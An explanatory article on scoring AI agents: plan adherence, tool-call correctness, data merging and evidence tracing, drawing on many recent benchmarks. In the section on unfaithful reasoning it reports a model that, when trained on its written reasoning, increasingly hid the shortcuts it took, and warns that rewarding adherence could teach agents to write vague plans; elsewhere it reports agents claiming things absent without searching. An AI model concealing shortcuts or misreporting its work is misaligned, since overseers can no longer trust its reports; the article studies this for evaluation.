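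An executor can enforce a plan's structure without finishing the plan. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans had an average of 13.7 steps, of which the agent completed 2.0. This was still its most successful mode on that benchmark, even though it ranked last in plan adherence. Probably many of the steps were unnecessary, or the agent did the important work early.

### Telling a bad choice from bad execution

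If an agent chooses sequential planning and fails, the mode may have been wrong for the task, or the agent may have carried it out badly. Oota and colleagues separate the two with forced dispatch, in which they run every mode on every task, whatever the model would have chosen. Let m(i,p) be 1 if mode p solves task i and 0 if it does not. With N tasks, the success rate of a single mode and of the best single mode are

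S(p) = (1/N) Σᵢ m(i,p), S* = maxₚ S(p).

The ceiling is the share of tasks that at least one mode solves, and the headroom H is the most that a perfect choice for each task could add to the best single mode:

ceiling = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₚ m(i,p), H = ceiling − S*.

If π(i) is the mode that the model chooses for task i, its success rate is

TSR(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ m(i,π(i)).

The researchers can look this up in the existing results, so they can test a new way of choosing modes without running the tasks again. The difference between the ceiling and TSR(π) is the share of tasks on which the chosen mode failed and another succeeded. For DeepSeek-V4, the tasks divide as follows:

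| Benchmark | Chosen mode succeeded | Chosen mode failed, another succeeded | Every mode failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 72.1% | 23.2% | 4.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.5% | 13.7% | 44.8% |
| WebArena | 46.0% | 27.6% | 26.4% |

On this reading, the choice of mode caused most of the failures on ALFWorld but not on SWE-bench Verified. But agents vary from run to run, so another mode may have succeeded only because it was another attempt. The researchers checked this by running the best single mode three times on each task. On ALFWorld, at least one of three search runs succeeded on 97.8 per cent of tasks, more than the 95.3 per cent that at least one of the four modes solved. On the other two benchmarks, the three-run result was within about a point and a half of the four-mode result. The middle column therefore overstates how often the model picked the wrong mode for a particular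 task.

Another check was whether the model's choices depended on the task at all. Suppose the model chooses mode p for nₚ of the tasks. If someone shuffled those choices at random among the tasks, the expected success rate would be

TSR_null = (1/N) Σₚ nₚ S(p).

When its mode choices were shuffled, DeepSeek-V4 had a success rate of 74.5 per cent on ALFWorld, slightly higher than the 72.1 per cent from its actual choices. No model's actual choices did reliably better than shuffled ones on any benchmark. DeepSeek-V4 did worse on ALFWorld than it would have by always using search, because it chose weaker modes too often overall. Adding examples of tasks paired with suitable modes to the prompt raised its success rate by up to 16 points on ALFWorld, but by much less on the other benchmarks.

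### How much of the gain comes from extra computation?

Search has an advantage that has nothing to do with following a plan, because it carries out more than three plans per task on average and keeps the best run. To measure this advantage, the researchers ran plain ReAct three times on each task and had the same judge pick one of the runs:

| Benchmark | Model | ReAct, one run | ReAct, best of three by the judge | Search | Hierarchical |
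|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 44% | 53% | 92% | 84% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 54% | 66% | 80% | 71% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 46% | 45% | 58% | 54% |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 33% | 39% | 58% | 40% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 38% | 41% | 40% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6 | 18% | 30% | 30% | 33% |

On ALFWorld, the extra attempts account for about a fifth of DeepSeek-V4's gain from search and half of Qwen's. On SWE-bench Verified, three ReAct runs did as well as search and came within about three points of the hierarchical mode, so extra computation could explain much of the improvement there.

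The comparison with the hierarchical mode is less exact. That mode makes only one attempt, but it calls the model more often and generates more text than plain ReAct. However, more text does not always lead to more success. On ALFWorld, search solved more tasks than the hierarchical mode while using less text.

Search also requires a fresh copy of the environment for each plan. This is easy to provide in a simulated household or a code repository. An agent that has sent an email or charged a customer cannot reset the environment, so the gains from search may not carry over to such work.

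### When should an agent leave its plan?

A departure from the plan may be a sensible response to something the agent has learned. In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to heat a tomato and throw it away. It had written one plan in case the tomato was in the fridge and another in case it was on the countertop. It opened the fridge, then reasonably changed course and took the tomato from the countertop. But it then spent almost all its remaining actions at the microwave, which neither the plan nor the task called for, and never reached the garbage can. A verifier that only checks for missing steps cannot distinguish the useful departure from the harmful one.

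Liu and colleagues found similar cases among the coding agents. In the first set of runs, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs only when it had no plan. After the researchers excluded problems with inconsistent outcomes, between 4 and 16 remained per model. With the standard plan, the agents had often written a faulty reproduction test and kept changing the program to satisfy it, whereas without the plan they skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Skipping the test may have been good judgement on these problems, but the researchers warn that the models may also have seen the solutions in training.

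They recommend using compliance as a warning sign during a run, not as a score to maximise. A low score could trigger a reminder or a revision of the plan. To judge a departure from the plan, an evaluator can look at the observation just before it. If the discount tool in the cloud-cost example returned an error, trying another source would be an adaptation. If the agent skipped the discounts even though the tool worked, it would need some other good reason.

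Another option is to let the agent revise its plan and to score its actions against the latest version. Oota and colleagues instruct their adherence judge to score this way. But an agent that keeps rewriting its plan to fit what it has just done will always look faithful. In their ALFWorld results, the sequential mode, which revises the plan as it goes, completed 100 per cent of its planned steps with all three models, but its success rate was only 55 to 66 per cent. An evaluator should therefore keep the original plan and every revision, and check whether new information justified each change.

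### Unwritten plans and unfaithful reasoning

A plain ReAct agent may never write a plan to compare its actions with. An evaluator can instead compare them with a standard workflow, as Liu and colleagues did for the agents without a plan. This shows how the agent tends to work, but not whether it did what it intended. Asking the agent for a plan makes adherence measurable but also changes its behaviour, as the different success rates with and without a plan show.

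An agent may not act on the plan it writes. A model's written reasoning can be an incomplete account of how it reached its answer, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) indicates. Training can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that trained a model directly on its written reasoning. During that run, the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

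An adherence score can show that the actions matched the plan, but not that the plan caused them. Developers who reward agents for high adherence also risk teaching them to write plans so vague that almost any run would fit. The rule-based verifier reduces this risk by ignoring steps that don't describe an action. If no steps are left to check, it excludes the run, so the number of excluded runs should be reported with the score.

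## How are tool calls scored?

A tool call can run without error and still fetch the wrong data. Evaluators therefore score several parts of a call separately, from the decision to use a tool to how the agent interprets the result.

### One call, six scores

Suppose a user asks a cloud-cost agent how much the payments team's cloud use in March cost. The provider invoices each month's use early in the following month. The agent makes this call:

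get_costs(team = payments, date_field = invoice_date, start = 1 March, end = 31 March)

The date field should have been usage_date. The tool adds up the invoices dated in March, which cover February's use, and returns $41,000. The agent then tells the user that March's use cost $41,000, when it cost $47,000.

An evaluator can score six parts of this call:

| Part | Decision rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
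| Need | 1[the agent calls a tool if the task requires one, and makes no call if it doesn't] | 1 |
| Choice | 1[t ∈ T*], where t is the chosen tool and T* is the set of suitable tools | 1 |
| Executability | 1[the tool exists, the arguments fit its format, and it accepts the call] | 1 |
| Argument values | 1[aₚ = aₚ* for every parameter p], where aₚ* is the correct value | 0 |
| Order | 1[the agent already has every value that the call depends on] | 1 |
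| Use of output | 1[the result supports everything the agent takes from it] | 1 |

The last score depends on what the tool returned. If the result was only a total, the agent repeated it accurately. If the result listed the day of use for each charge, the agent would score 0 because it should have noticed that the days were in February.

Microsoft's *agent evaluators* also score tool selection, inputs, call success and the use of outputs separately. The rate for a set of runs is the number of calls that pass a check divided by the total number of calls. Some published rates combine several checks. For example, argument accuracy in *AI Agent Systems* (2026) requires a call to have both a valid format and the right meaning, so a low score does not show which was missing.

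### What the checks can and cannot detect

Whether a task needs a tool depends partly on the model. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tests the decision to call a tool in 18 environments, with tasks ranging from those a model can usually do unaided to those that are impossible without a tool. A model can predict the output of print(2+3) without running it, but it may make a mistake when tracing 20 rounds of an algorithm. An unnecessary call wastes time and money, while a missing call can lead to an invented answer, so it helps to report the two errors separately.

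When an agent chooses the wrong tool, the score does not show why. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) proposes planting "canaries", copies of a real tool with one property changed. One canary takes the same inputs as the real tool, but its description reveals that it returns old, stored data. An agent that picks it has overlooked this part of the description. Another canary has a required argument that the agent cannot supply.

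Ordinary software can check whether a call is executable. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a call as executable if the tool is available, the arguments fit its format, the conditions for using it hold, and any value taken from an earlier step exists and has the right type. The definition therefore also covers the order of calls. The scorer replays the calls one by one and needs no LLM judge. As the paper notes, an executable call can still have the wrong meaning, so the date-field call would pass this check.

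Some tools report success even when they have ignored part of the request. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a commercial people-search service that received a company-size range in the wrong format. The service dropped the range without an error message and returned 160,884 records, most of them from companies outside that range. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) proposes changing the filter's value and checking whether the result changes. The trace from IBM's cloud-cost agent contained similar evidence, since requests for four different applications returned the same entities. Changing the filter's value would not reveal the wrong date field, though, because switching from March to April would still change the total.

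To catch that error, an evaluator needs the correct argument values or a judge that understands the request. Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026), in *Agent Seer*, use an LLM judge, as does Agent GPA, a framework that divides traces into goals, plans and actions. The *Agent Seer* judge scores arguments on completeness, name, value, type, format and relevance. A wrong value also lowers the scores for type, format and relevance. If all four fall to zero, the date-field call scores 2/6 ≈ 0.33 for its arguments. The judge then averages this with the scores for need and choice, and leaves out order because there is only one call:

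(1 + 1 + 0.33) / 3 ≈ 0.78.

A call that led to a wrong answer would therefore get a fairly good overall score. An evaluator who saw only the average could easily miss the problem.

Karumuri and colleagues found that wrong values were the most common argument fault, four to five times as frequent as any other. However, a language model wrote their test scenarios, so agents in real use may have a different mix of faults.

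### TRAJECT-Bench

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) scores the choice of tools and their arguments across long series of calls. It has 1,228 working tools from ten fields, including travel, finance, weather and music. The researchers ran each tool to check that it worked, rewrote vague descriptions and removed duplicates.

There are two kinds of task. In a parallel task, the calls don't depend on one another. A language model received a type of task, such as finding accommodation, and wrote a set of three to more than ten calls. It then wrote two requests for each set, a simple one that states what the user wants and a hard one that only implies it. For example, a hard request may ask for "somewhere that past guests have loved", which should lead the agent to sort hotels by review score.

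In a sequential task, each call needs output from an earlier one. The researchers drew a graph with an arrow from one tool to another wherever the first tool's output could be the second's input. They used this graph to write chains of tools by hand, and a language model filled in the details and wrote the requests. People checked the requests for both kinds of task. The paper's text gives a total of 5,670 requests, but its breakdown by field adds up to 5,870.

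With G for the reference tools and S for the agent's, the main scores are:

- Exact match: 1[S = G]. This compares only the names of the tools.
- Inclusion: |S ∩ G| / |G|, which is recall over the required tools.
- Usage: the share of calls in which every argument matches the reference, after software has standardised details such as date formats and capital letters.
- Accuracy: whether an LLM judge finds that the final answer matches the reference answer.

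A further LLM judge rates from the calls alone how well they would solve the task, for cases where there is no reference.

The date-field call would pass exact match and inclusion but fail usage. The test covered ten models, all from 2025 and now well behind the best. Three of them show the pattern:

| Model | Requests | Exact match | Inclusion | Usage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4 | Simple parallel | 84.6% | 85.5% | 83.9% | 90.5% |
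| Claude-4 | Hard parallel | 44.5% | 66.8% | 79.4% | 51.7% |
| Claude-4 | Sequential | 81.9% | 83.2% | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT5-mini | Simple parallel | 81.7% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT5-mini | Hard parallel | 15.5% | 58.9% | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT5-mini | Sequential | 69.3% | 71.5% | 69.2% | 67.7% |
| Claude-3.7 | Simple parallel | 67.6% | 74.6% | 70.6% | 71.4% |
| Claude-3.7 | Hard parallel | 13.5% | 55.4% | 60.3% | 24.6% |
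| Claude-3.7 | Sequential | 58.3% | 72.4% | 58.4% | 57.3% |

The simple and hard requests have the same reference calls, so the large drop in scores between them comes from the wording. The models could find the right tools when the user stated what they wanted, but often failed to infer it from hints.

On hard requests, usage is higher than inclusion. That would be impossible if a missing tool counted as a wrong call, so usage probably covers only calls where the agent chose a correct tool. If so, an agent that finds few of the required tools can still score high on usage.

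GPT5-mini matched the reference tools on 15.5 per cent of the hard requests but answered 38.0 per cent correctly. So it got the right answer with a different set of tools on at least 22 per cent of the hard requests. It may have found a valid alternative, made an unnecessary extra call or already had the answer.

The reference calls also contain errors. One published travel task asks for hotel reviews from Priceline, and its reference call contains hotel number 700022612. Neither version of the request mentions this number, so an agent could probably match it only by copying a default value from the tool's description. The reference call also returned an error instead of reviews.

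### What goes wrong in longer sequences

Every model's exact-match score fell as the number of tools increased, with the steepest drop between three and five tools. Claude-4 and DeepSeek held up best, while o4-mini and Kimi-k2 collapsed beyond seven tools. He et al. conclude that the main bottleneck is the step from short to medium-length sequences.

But as with long plans, exact match would fall even if every choice were equally hard. An agent that chose each tool correctly 90 per cent of the time would get three tools right 73 per cent of the time, five 59 per cent and seven 48 per cent, so the drop would be steepest at the start. To show that individual choices become harder, the researchers would need to report inclusion for each length. A constant error rate is less likely to explain the collapse beyond seven tools.

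The researchers also read failed runs and found four common faults:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Confusing similar tools | The user wanted hotel amenity codes, but the model chose a tool for Airbnb amenities |
| Ignoring a tool's parameters | The user wanted airports in France, but the model chose an airport tool that cannot filter by country |
| Making unnecessary calls | The user asked about hotels and airports in Switzerland, but the model also searched for railway stations |
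| Missing an implied wish | The user wanted a place that past guests had loved, but the model searched by location without sorting by reviews |

Agents made some wrong choices because they were never shown the right tool. When there are too many tools to fit in the context, a search program first picks out a few that look relevant. On hard requests, these programs found only about half of the required tools. A ReAct agent running on Claude-4 had an exact-match score of 3.1 per cent on hard requests when the search ran once at the start, and 47.2 per cent when it ran again at every turn. An evaluator should therefore record which tools the agent was shown, as well as which one it picked.

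He and colleagues write that ReAct consistently improves tool use. When Claude-4 had all the tools for the relevant field, ReAct slightly raised its exact match with the reference tools on hard requests, from 44.5 to 46.3 per cent, but the accuracy of its answers fell from 51.7 to 41.8 per cent.

### Right tool, valid call, wrong values

Huang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tools as Continuous Flow for Evolving Agentic Reasoning*, scored tool choice, executability and argument values separately. They used 140 test cases from the telecom and retail tasks of τ²-bench. The agent receives the record of a run so far and has to make the next call or stop. The results below are for agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and for a simple rule that the researchers included as a baseline:

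| Method | Right tool | Call runs | Right argument values | "Success" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 13% | 94% | 43% | 12% |
| Prompt plus a similar example (RAG Planning) | 52% | 100% | 35% | 52% |
| FlowAgent, the researchers' method | 77% | 96% | 59% | 76% |
| Simple rule (State Key Majority) | 76% | 64% | 24% | 54% |

Whether a call runs and whether the agent made the right decision need separate scores, because a method can do much better on one than the other. Every call from RAG Planning ran, but only about half its decisions were right, and its argument values were worse than the plain prompt's. The simple rule chose the right tool almost as often as FlowAgent, but more than a third of its calls failed.

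In this study, a call is a success if it uses the right tool and runs, even if the argument values are wrong. The date-field call would count as a success. The tool score also includes decisions to stop, so a program that always stopped would score 27 per cent. The plain prompt scored lower, even though 94 per cent of its calls ran.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the choice of tool fixed and removed a check that compares the call with the current state of the database. The share of calls that ran fell from 96 to 89 per cent, but the score for argument values fell only from 56 to 55 per cent. The check prevented calls that the software would have rejected anyway, but did little about wrong values that the software would accept.

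### Is a failed call a mistake?

Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026), in *MCP-Cosmos*, found that the agent with the most failed calls also scored highest on task fulfilment. They compared a plain ReAct agent with agents that plan using a "world model", a language model that predicts what each tool would return. The planning agents try out calls on the world model and settle on a plan before using the real tools. All the agents ran on gpt-oss-120b and attempted 24 tasks that each needed tools from two or three services. An LLM judge scored task fulfilment out of 100.

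| Agent | World model | Task fulfilment | Successful calls | Calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | 46.8 | 77.7% | 7.04 | 50,000 |
| ReAct-Plan-Exec | gpt-oss-120b | 38.5 | 100% | 2.83 | 115,000 |
| SPIRAL-Exec | gpt-oss-120b | 32.8 | 100% | 2.42 | 90,000 |
| SPIRAL-Exec | AWM-4B | 31.6 | 100% | 1.46 | 302,000 |

ReAct made about 1.6 failed calls and 5.5 successful ones per task, roughly twice as many successful calls as any planning agent. It could also react to real results, whereas the planning agents had to follow their plans because the researchers had switched off replanning to save money. Both differences could explain its lead better than its failed calls could.

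The planning agents' perfect success rates may partly reflect how the researchers recorded tool calls. In their published algorithm, a planning agent's trace includes only the calls that succeeded. If they calculated the rate from that trace, it would be 100 per cent no matter how many calls failed.

Although ReAct led on fulfilment, its answers scored only 36.6 for how well the tool results supported them, compared with 51.0 for SPIRAL-Exec with the gpt-oss-120b world model. Some of the apparent fulfilment may therefore have rested on unsupported claims. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 running the agents instead, ReAct led on both scores.

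A failed call can be useful. An agent may try an identifier to find out whether it exists, or learn from an error message which argument is missing. Rezaeian and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a contact, had the call rejected, looked up the identifier it needed and then succeeded. The failed attempt added one extra call and did no damage. A failed payment or a half-finished update could be much more serious.

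They also measured how often agents recover. Let q be the share of runs with no invalid call, s the success rate of those runs, and r the recovery rate, which is the success rate of all the other runs. Then

overall success rate = qs + (1 − q)r.

In one test, an agent on Llama-4 Maverick followed a plan that nobody had checked. Only 10 of its 200 runs had no invalid tool call, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190 runs, 138 (73%) also succeeded, which made the overall success rate 74%. Most of the successful runs therefore included an invalid call.

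Plain ReAct rarely recovered from invalid calls in the same test, which uses tasks from the widely used Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. With GPT-5.4, 61 of its runs had an invalid call and none of them succeeded. On ToolSandbox, it recovered in 27 per cent of such runs. A failed call therefore doesn't reliably show whether an agent is exploring or stuck, but an evaluator can check the next few steps. An agent that changes the argument named in the error message is recovering, while one that repeats the same call is probably stuck.

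### Why the number of calls is not enough

Ganapavarapu and Patel wanted to reward agents that avoid failed and unnecessary calls, so they proposed a score called Execution Quality. If u is the percentage of calls that succeed and c is the average number of calls per task, then

Execution Quality = ½ [u + 100 × (c_max − c) / (c_max − c_min)],

where c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest averages among the agents in the comparison. SPIRAL-Exec with AWM-4B made the fewest calls and got a perfect 100, although it had the lowest task fulfilment in the table. ReAct got 38.9. An agent can do well on this score by giving up early, and the researchers themselves advise reading it alongside task completion.

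The score also depends on which other agents take part. In one comparison, ReAct made 7.04 calls and scored 0 out of 100 for economy because no other agent made more. In the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a planning agent made 7.12 calls and scored 79 because ReAct made 29.78. Adding Execution Quality to the overall score in that second comparison moved ReAct from first to sixth of seven agents, even though its task fulfilment was 66.6 and no other agent's was above 51.0.

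*Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) found a similar problem with simple agents. Those that made few calls typically did so because they could not sustain the long series of steps that complex requests need.

Dividing the number of calls by the success rate can still favour the agent that fulfils less of the task. If task fulfilment is treated as a success rate, ReAct needs about 15 calls per success, while SPIRAL-Exec with AWM-4B, which fulfils less of the task, needs fewer than 5. A fairer comparison counts calls only on tasks that both agents completed, and reports the completion rates next to the counts. It should also include other resources, such as tokens and time. SPIRAL-Exec with AWM-4B made about a fifth as many calls as ReAct, but it used six times as many tokens and took nine times as long.

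## How is the merging of data from several sources scored?

Vo and colleagues scored data consolidation, the merging of results from several sources, without defining a correct merge. A more useful score separates the ways a merge can go wrong:

| Error | Example in a cloud-cost review |
|---|---|
| Wrong match | The payroll application gets the payments application's bill |
| Missing record | An application that both sources cover is absent from the merged table |
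| Duplicate | One application appears twice because two systems name it differently |
| Conflicting units or dates | The agent adds dollars to thousands of dollars, or pairs March costs with February usage |
| Unsupported value | The agent fills an empty cell with a figure that no source supplied |

Database engineers have long merged data from several sources by hand. *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (Steiner and Bizer, 2026) divides this work into four steps. Schema matching finds columns that mean the same thing in different sources, and value normalization converts their contents to common formats and units. Entity matching finds records that describe the same thing. Data fusion combines those records and resolves any conflicts between them.

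### Scoring a merged table

Suppose a monitoring tool counts each application's machines and a billing tool lists its costs for March, but the two tools use different names. Experts match them like this:

| Monitoring name | Machines | Billing name | March cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 12 | pay-core | $47,000 |
| Payroll | 4 | pay-hr | $9,000 |
| Search | 20 | find-svc | $31,000 |
| Reports | 6 | bi-dash | $12,000 |
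| Login | 3 | auth | $5,000 |

The agent confuses pay-core with pay-hr, so Payments gets a cost of $9,000 and Payroll $47,000. It matches Search and Reports correctly and leaves out Login. Precision and recall work as they do for plans, with rows in place of steps. Two of the agent's four rows are right, so precision is 2/4 = 0.50. The experts' table has five rows, so recall is 2/5 = 0.40, and F1 is about 0.44.

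If the agent had also listed find-svc as a separate application, precision would fall to 2/5, and any total would count its $31,000 twice.

Scoring whole rows is strict, because one wrong cell spoils the row. *A-MapReduce* (2026) gives formulas for both rows and single cells. As printed, its cell formula treats a table as an unordered collection of values, each labelled at most with its column. By that rule the swapped costs are not errors, since $9,000 and $47,000 both belong in the cost column. A scorer can avoid this by matching the rows first and then comparing cells within each pair. For the numbers in the agent's table, the three rules give:

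| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rows | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Cells, after matching rows by application | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Cells, regardless of row | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The agent might write from this table, "Payroll is your most expensive application at $47,000 a month, although it runs on only four machines, so it is the best place to look for savings." The sentence is clear, agrees with the merged table, and takes both of its figures from a tool, but payroll actually costs $9,000 a month. An LLM judge that checked the summary against the merged table would find nothing wrong. Similarly, the IBM agent's trace shows it accurately merging entity lists that were already wrong.

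*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies table scores to agents that collect facts from many web pages. One of its 200 tasks asks for every Taylor Swift concert over about fifteen years, and the correct table has 533 rows and five columns. The best system in 2025 got the whole table right on 5.1 per cent of tasks, though with enough retries cell-level F1 approached 80 per cent. Tiny error rates add up, as they do with exact match on long plans. An agent that got each of the concert table's 2,665 cells right 99.9 per cent of the time would get the whole table right in about 7 per cent of attempts.

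The scorer also has to decide when two differently worded cells agree. In the version of the WideSearch scoring that *Web$hell* (2026) describes, a language model aligns differently worded names before the software matches rows. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean benchmark of the same kind, uses fixed rules that remove units from numbers and accept a difference of up to 5 per cent. If the correct cost were $47,000, an answer of $45,000 would therefore pass, and €47,000 probably would too. These rules may be reasonable for facts from the web, but they are too loose for a bill.

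### Separating retrieval errors from reporting errors

A score for the merged table does not show whether the agent fetched the wrong data or misreported the right data. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, separate the two in an agent that answers questions about a person's sleep. The data come from a sensor under the mattress and a watch. A language model turns each question into a database query, the database does the arithmetic, and the model explains the result. The researchers apply four checks:

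| Check | Passes if |
|---|---|
| M1: query runs | The database executes the query without a syntax error |
| M2: query matches intent | The query asks for the right period, comparison and measurement |
| M3: data correct | The returned numbers match a manual calculation |
| M4: answer faithful | The reply describes the returned data without distortion |

If M3 fails and M4 passes, the agent has accurately reported wrong data. If M3 passes and M4 fails, it had the right data and misreported it. The call that fetched invoices dated in March instead of March's use would pass M1 and M4 but fail M2 and M3. M2 can also fail alone, for example when a query for "this week" runs a few days into the future. The period is wrong, but the numbers may still be right because no future readings exist.

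The test had 30 questions in each of three categories: simple lookups, comparisons, and questions about periods with no data. A language model wrote the questions from a few examples. The agent passed all four checks on every simple lookup and on most comparisons, and its errors fell into three groups:

- When a question compared two periods, such as this week and last week, some queries combined the data before filtering it by date and failed to run (M1).
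- Some queries for "this week" extended into the future (M2).
- When two devices gave different values for the same measurement and period, some queries combined both readings (M2).

The last of these is a consolidation error, because the agent counted the same night's sleep from two sources. Lee and colleagues classify it as an intent error, along with misread dates, so an engineer could not tell from a low M2 score which of the two to fix. They plan to set rules for which device takes priority. They don't report how many questions failed in each way. Real users may also ask harder questions than the synthetic ones.

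### Did the agent look?

If Login is missing from the agent's merged table, the agent may have searched the billing data and overlooked the entry, or it may never have searched that data. The difference matters more when an agent says that something does not exist, because it may have guessed correctly without searching.

*GroundEval* uses fixed rules to check this kind of claim, along with two other uses of evidence. Its tests take place in a simulated company with 72 people and nine systems, including email, chat and customer records:

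| Track | Example question | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Did anyone write a report after this incident? | Whether the agent searched the places where the report would be |
| Perspective | Could Morgan have known by 5 March that a customer might leave? | Whether the agent used only documents that Morgan could open and that existed by then |
| Counterfactual | Would the report have come sooner if the team had resolved the problem earlier? | Whether the agent found both events and the recorded link between them |

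To set up such a test, the software records an agent's run and drafts a list of required searches, permitted documents and time limits, which a person then corrects. Each later run gets an answer score S_ans and a trajectory score S_traj for the evidence the agent gathered. If v is the rate at which its tool calls broke access or time limits, the combined score is

S = (w_a S_ans + w_t S_traj)(1 − v)².

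The weights w_a and w_t are 0.3 and 0.7 for Silence, 0.4 and 0.6 for Perspective, and 0.5 each for Counterfactual. A violation rate of 50 per cent cuts the score to a quarter, so correct answers cannot make up for frequent violations.

In one Silence run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find out whether a certain page had been created on 2 March. It replied that there was no such page, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. The answer score was 0 and the trajectory score was 0.273, for a combined score of 0.7 × 0.273 ≈ 0.19. Two LLM judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, gave the same reply 0.90 and 0.85, and Kimi praised the agent for checking all the activity on that date.

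The judges saw only the question and the reply, so they could not know what the agent had opened. The comparison is a good argument for giving evaluators the trace, but it is based on a single reply and does not show that fixed rules beat a judge that has the trace.

The overall results raise a doubt about the test itself. DeepSeek answered all 96 questions twice, once with search tools and once with no access to the company's data:

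| Track | Answer score without tools | Answer score with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Perspective | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Counterfactual | 0.22 | 0.06 |

On two of the three tracks, the agent did better with no evidence. Perhaps partial evidence misled it, or the wording of the questions gave away some answers. The trajectory scores are easier to interpret, since they record what the agent opened. But they cover only recorded tool calls, so if the harness puts a document directly into the prompt, the trace will not show that the agent used it.

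### Tracing each value to its source

An evaluator can also work backwards from the answer and trace each value to the tool output it came from. The data-faithfulness check that Cao and colleagues applied to customer-service agents tests whether the facts come from the tools. Tracing each value also lets the evaluator check whether it still describes the same thing as it did in the source.

Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, do this for agents that answer questions about American company filings. Software extracts each number from the agent's report, finds the cited passage, and makes three checks:

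- Value: the digits match the source, or the arithmetic is right.
- Binding: the number belongs to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the agent gives for it.
- Support: the source is authoritative and backs both the number and its description.

One question was how many shares of Take-Two, a games company, the Point72 group of investment firms held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number was in a filing, but it was only one firm's holding. The group as a whole held 2,854,645 shares, reported across three filings. The answer passes the value check but fails the other two.

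The researchers call this a "right number, wrong account" error. If Vᵢ and Bᵢ are 1 when claim i passes the value and binding checks and 0 otherwise, the error rate over N claims is

r = (1/N) Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ).

| Agent | Pass value check | Pass binding check | Right number, wrong account | Share of all failing claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 77% |
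| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 68% |

The shares in the last column are partly due to the definitions, because a claim also counts as a binding failure when the agent does correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without these cases, the shares fall to 72, 62 and 54 per cent.

Group totals, which often require the agent to combine several firms' holdings, were by far the hardest claims to get right. Only 42 to 48 per cent of them passed the binding check, compared with 88 to 100 per cent of claims about one firm's position. In half of the "wrong account" errors on group totals, the agent reported one firm's own holding, as in the Point72 case. Merging may not be the only cause, because each agent could make only six searches and may never have found the other firms' filings. The questions cover only nine groups with more than one member.

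A simpler test would accept a number if it appears anywhere in the tool outputs. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found that such a test accepts 87 to 95 per cent of misattributed numbers. They studied papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments and labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. In one case, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, and the entry that best fitted the sentence was a configuration setting.

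Their own checker also compares words. Let C be the set of words around the number in the paper and E the set of words that label a matching entry in the files. The entry's score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|).

The checker then repeats the search with ten false values close to the true one, such as 0.4573 in place of 0.4583. It certifies the claim only if the best score for the true value is at least 0.12 and no false value scores as high. This guards against chance matches in files full of similar numbers.

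The checker certified only 23 per cent of the claims, but people could trace most of the others when they looked. An uncertified number therefore needs a closer look but is not necessarily wrong. The method would struggle with the cloud-cost merge because "Payroll" and "pay-hr" have no word in common. It would leave correct matches like this one uncertified unless someone supplied a list of equivalent names.

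Some agents cite a source for each statement as they write, which makes tracing easier, but the citations can be wrong. *TRACER* (2026) lists citations of tool calls that never happened and citations of one result when the agent had relied on another. Another sign of a bad citation is that removing the cited evidence doesn't change the output.

### Benchmarks with several databases

Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, built a benchmark of 104 questions that each require at least two databases. They interviewed six companies about their data, then made public datasets messy in the same ways. For 73 per cent of the questions, the agent has to match identifiers that differ between databases, such as bid_123 and bref_123 for the same book. The best of three agents, running on GPT-5.5, answered 57 per cent correctly on average.

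The researchers defined the causes of failure by reading traces, and then had GPT-5 label 196 failed runs. They repeated the labelling with GPT-5.4. Among the runs that ended in a wrong answer, the two judges found:

| Cause | Example | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementation | A search for the publication year picks up part of the book's ISBN | 57% | 44% |
| Wrong plan | The agent averages each book's average rating instead of all the ratings | 31% | 42% |
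| Wrong data | The agent looks for a book's language in the wrong column | 11% | 13% |
| No real attempt | The agent refuses without using a tool | 1% | 1% |

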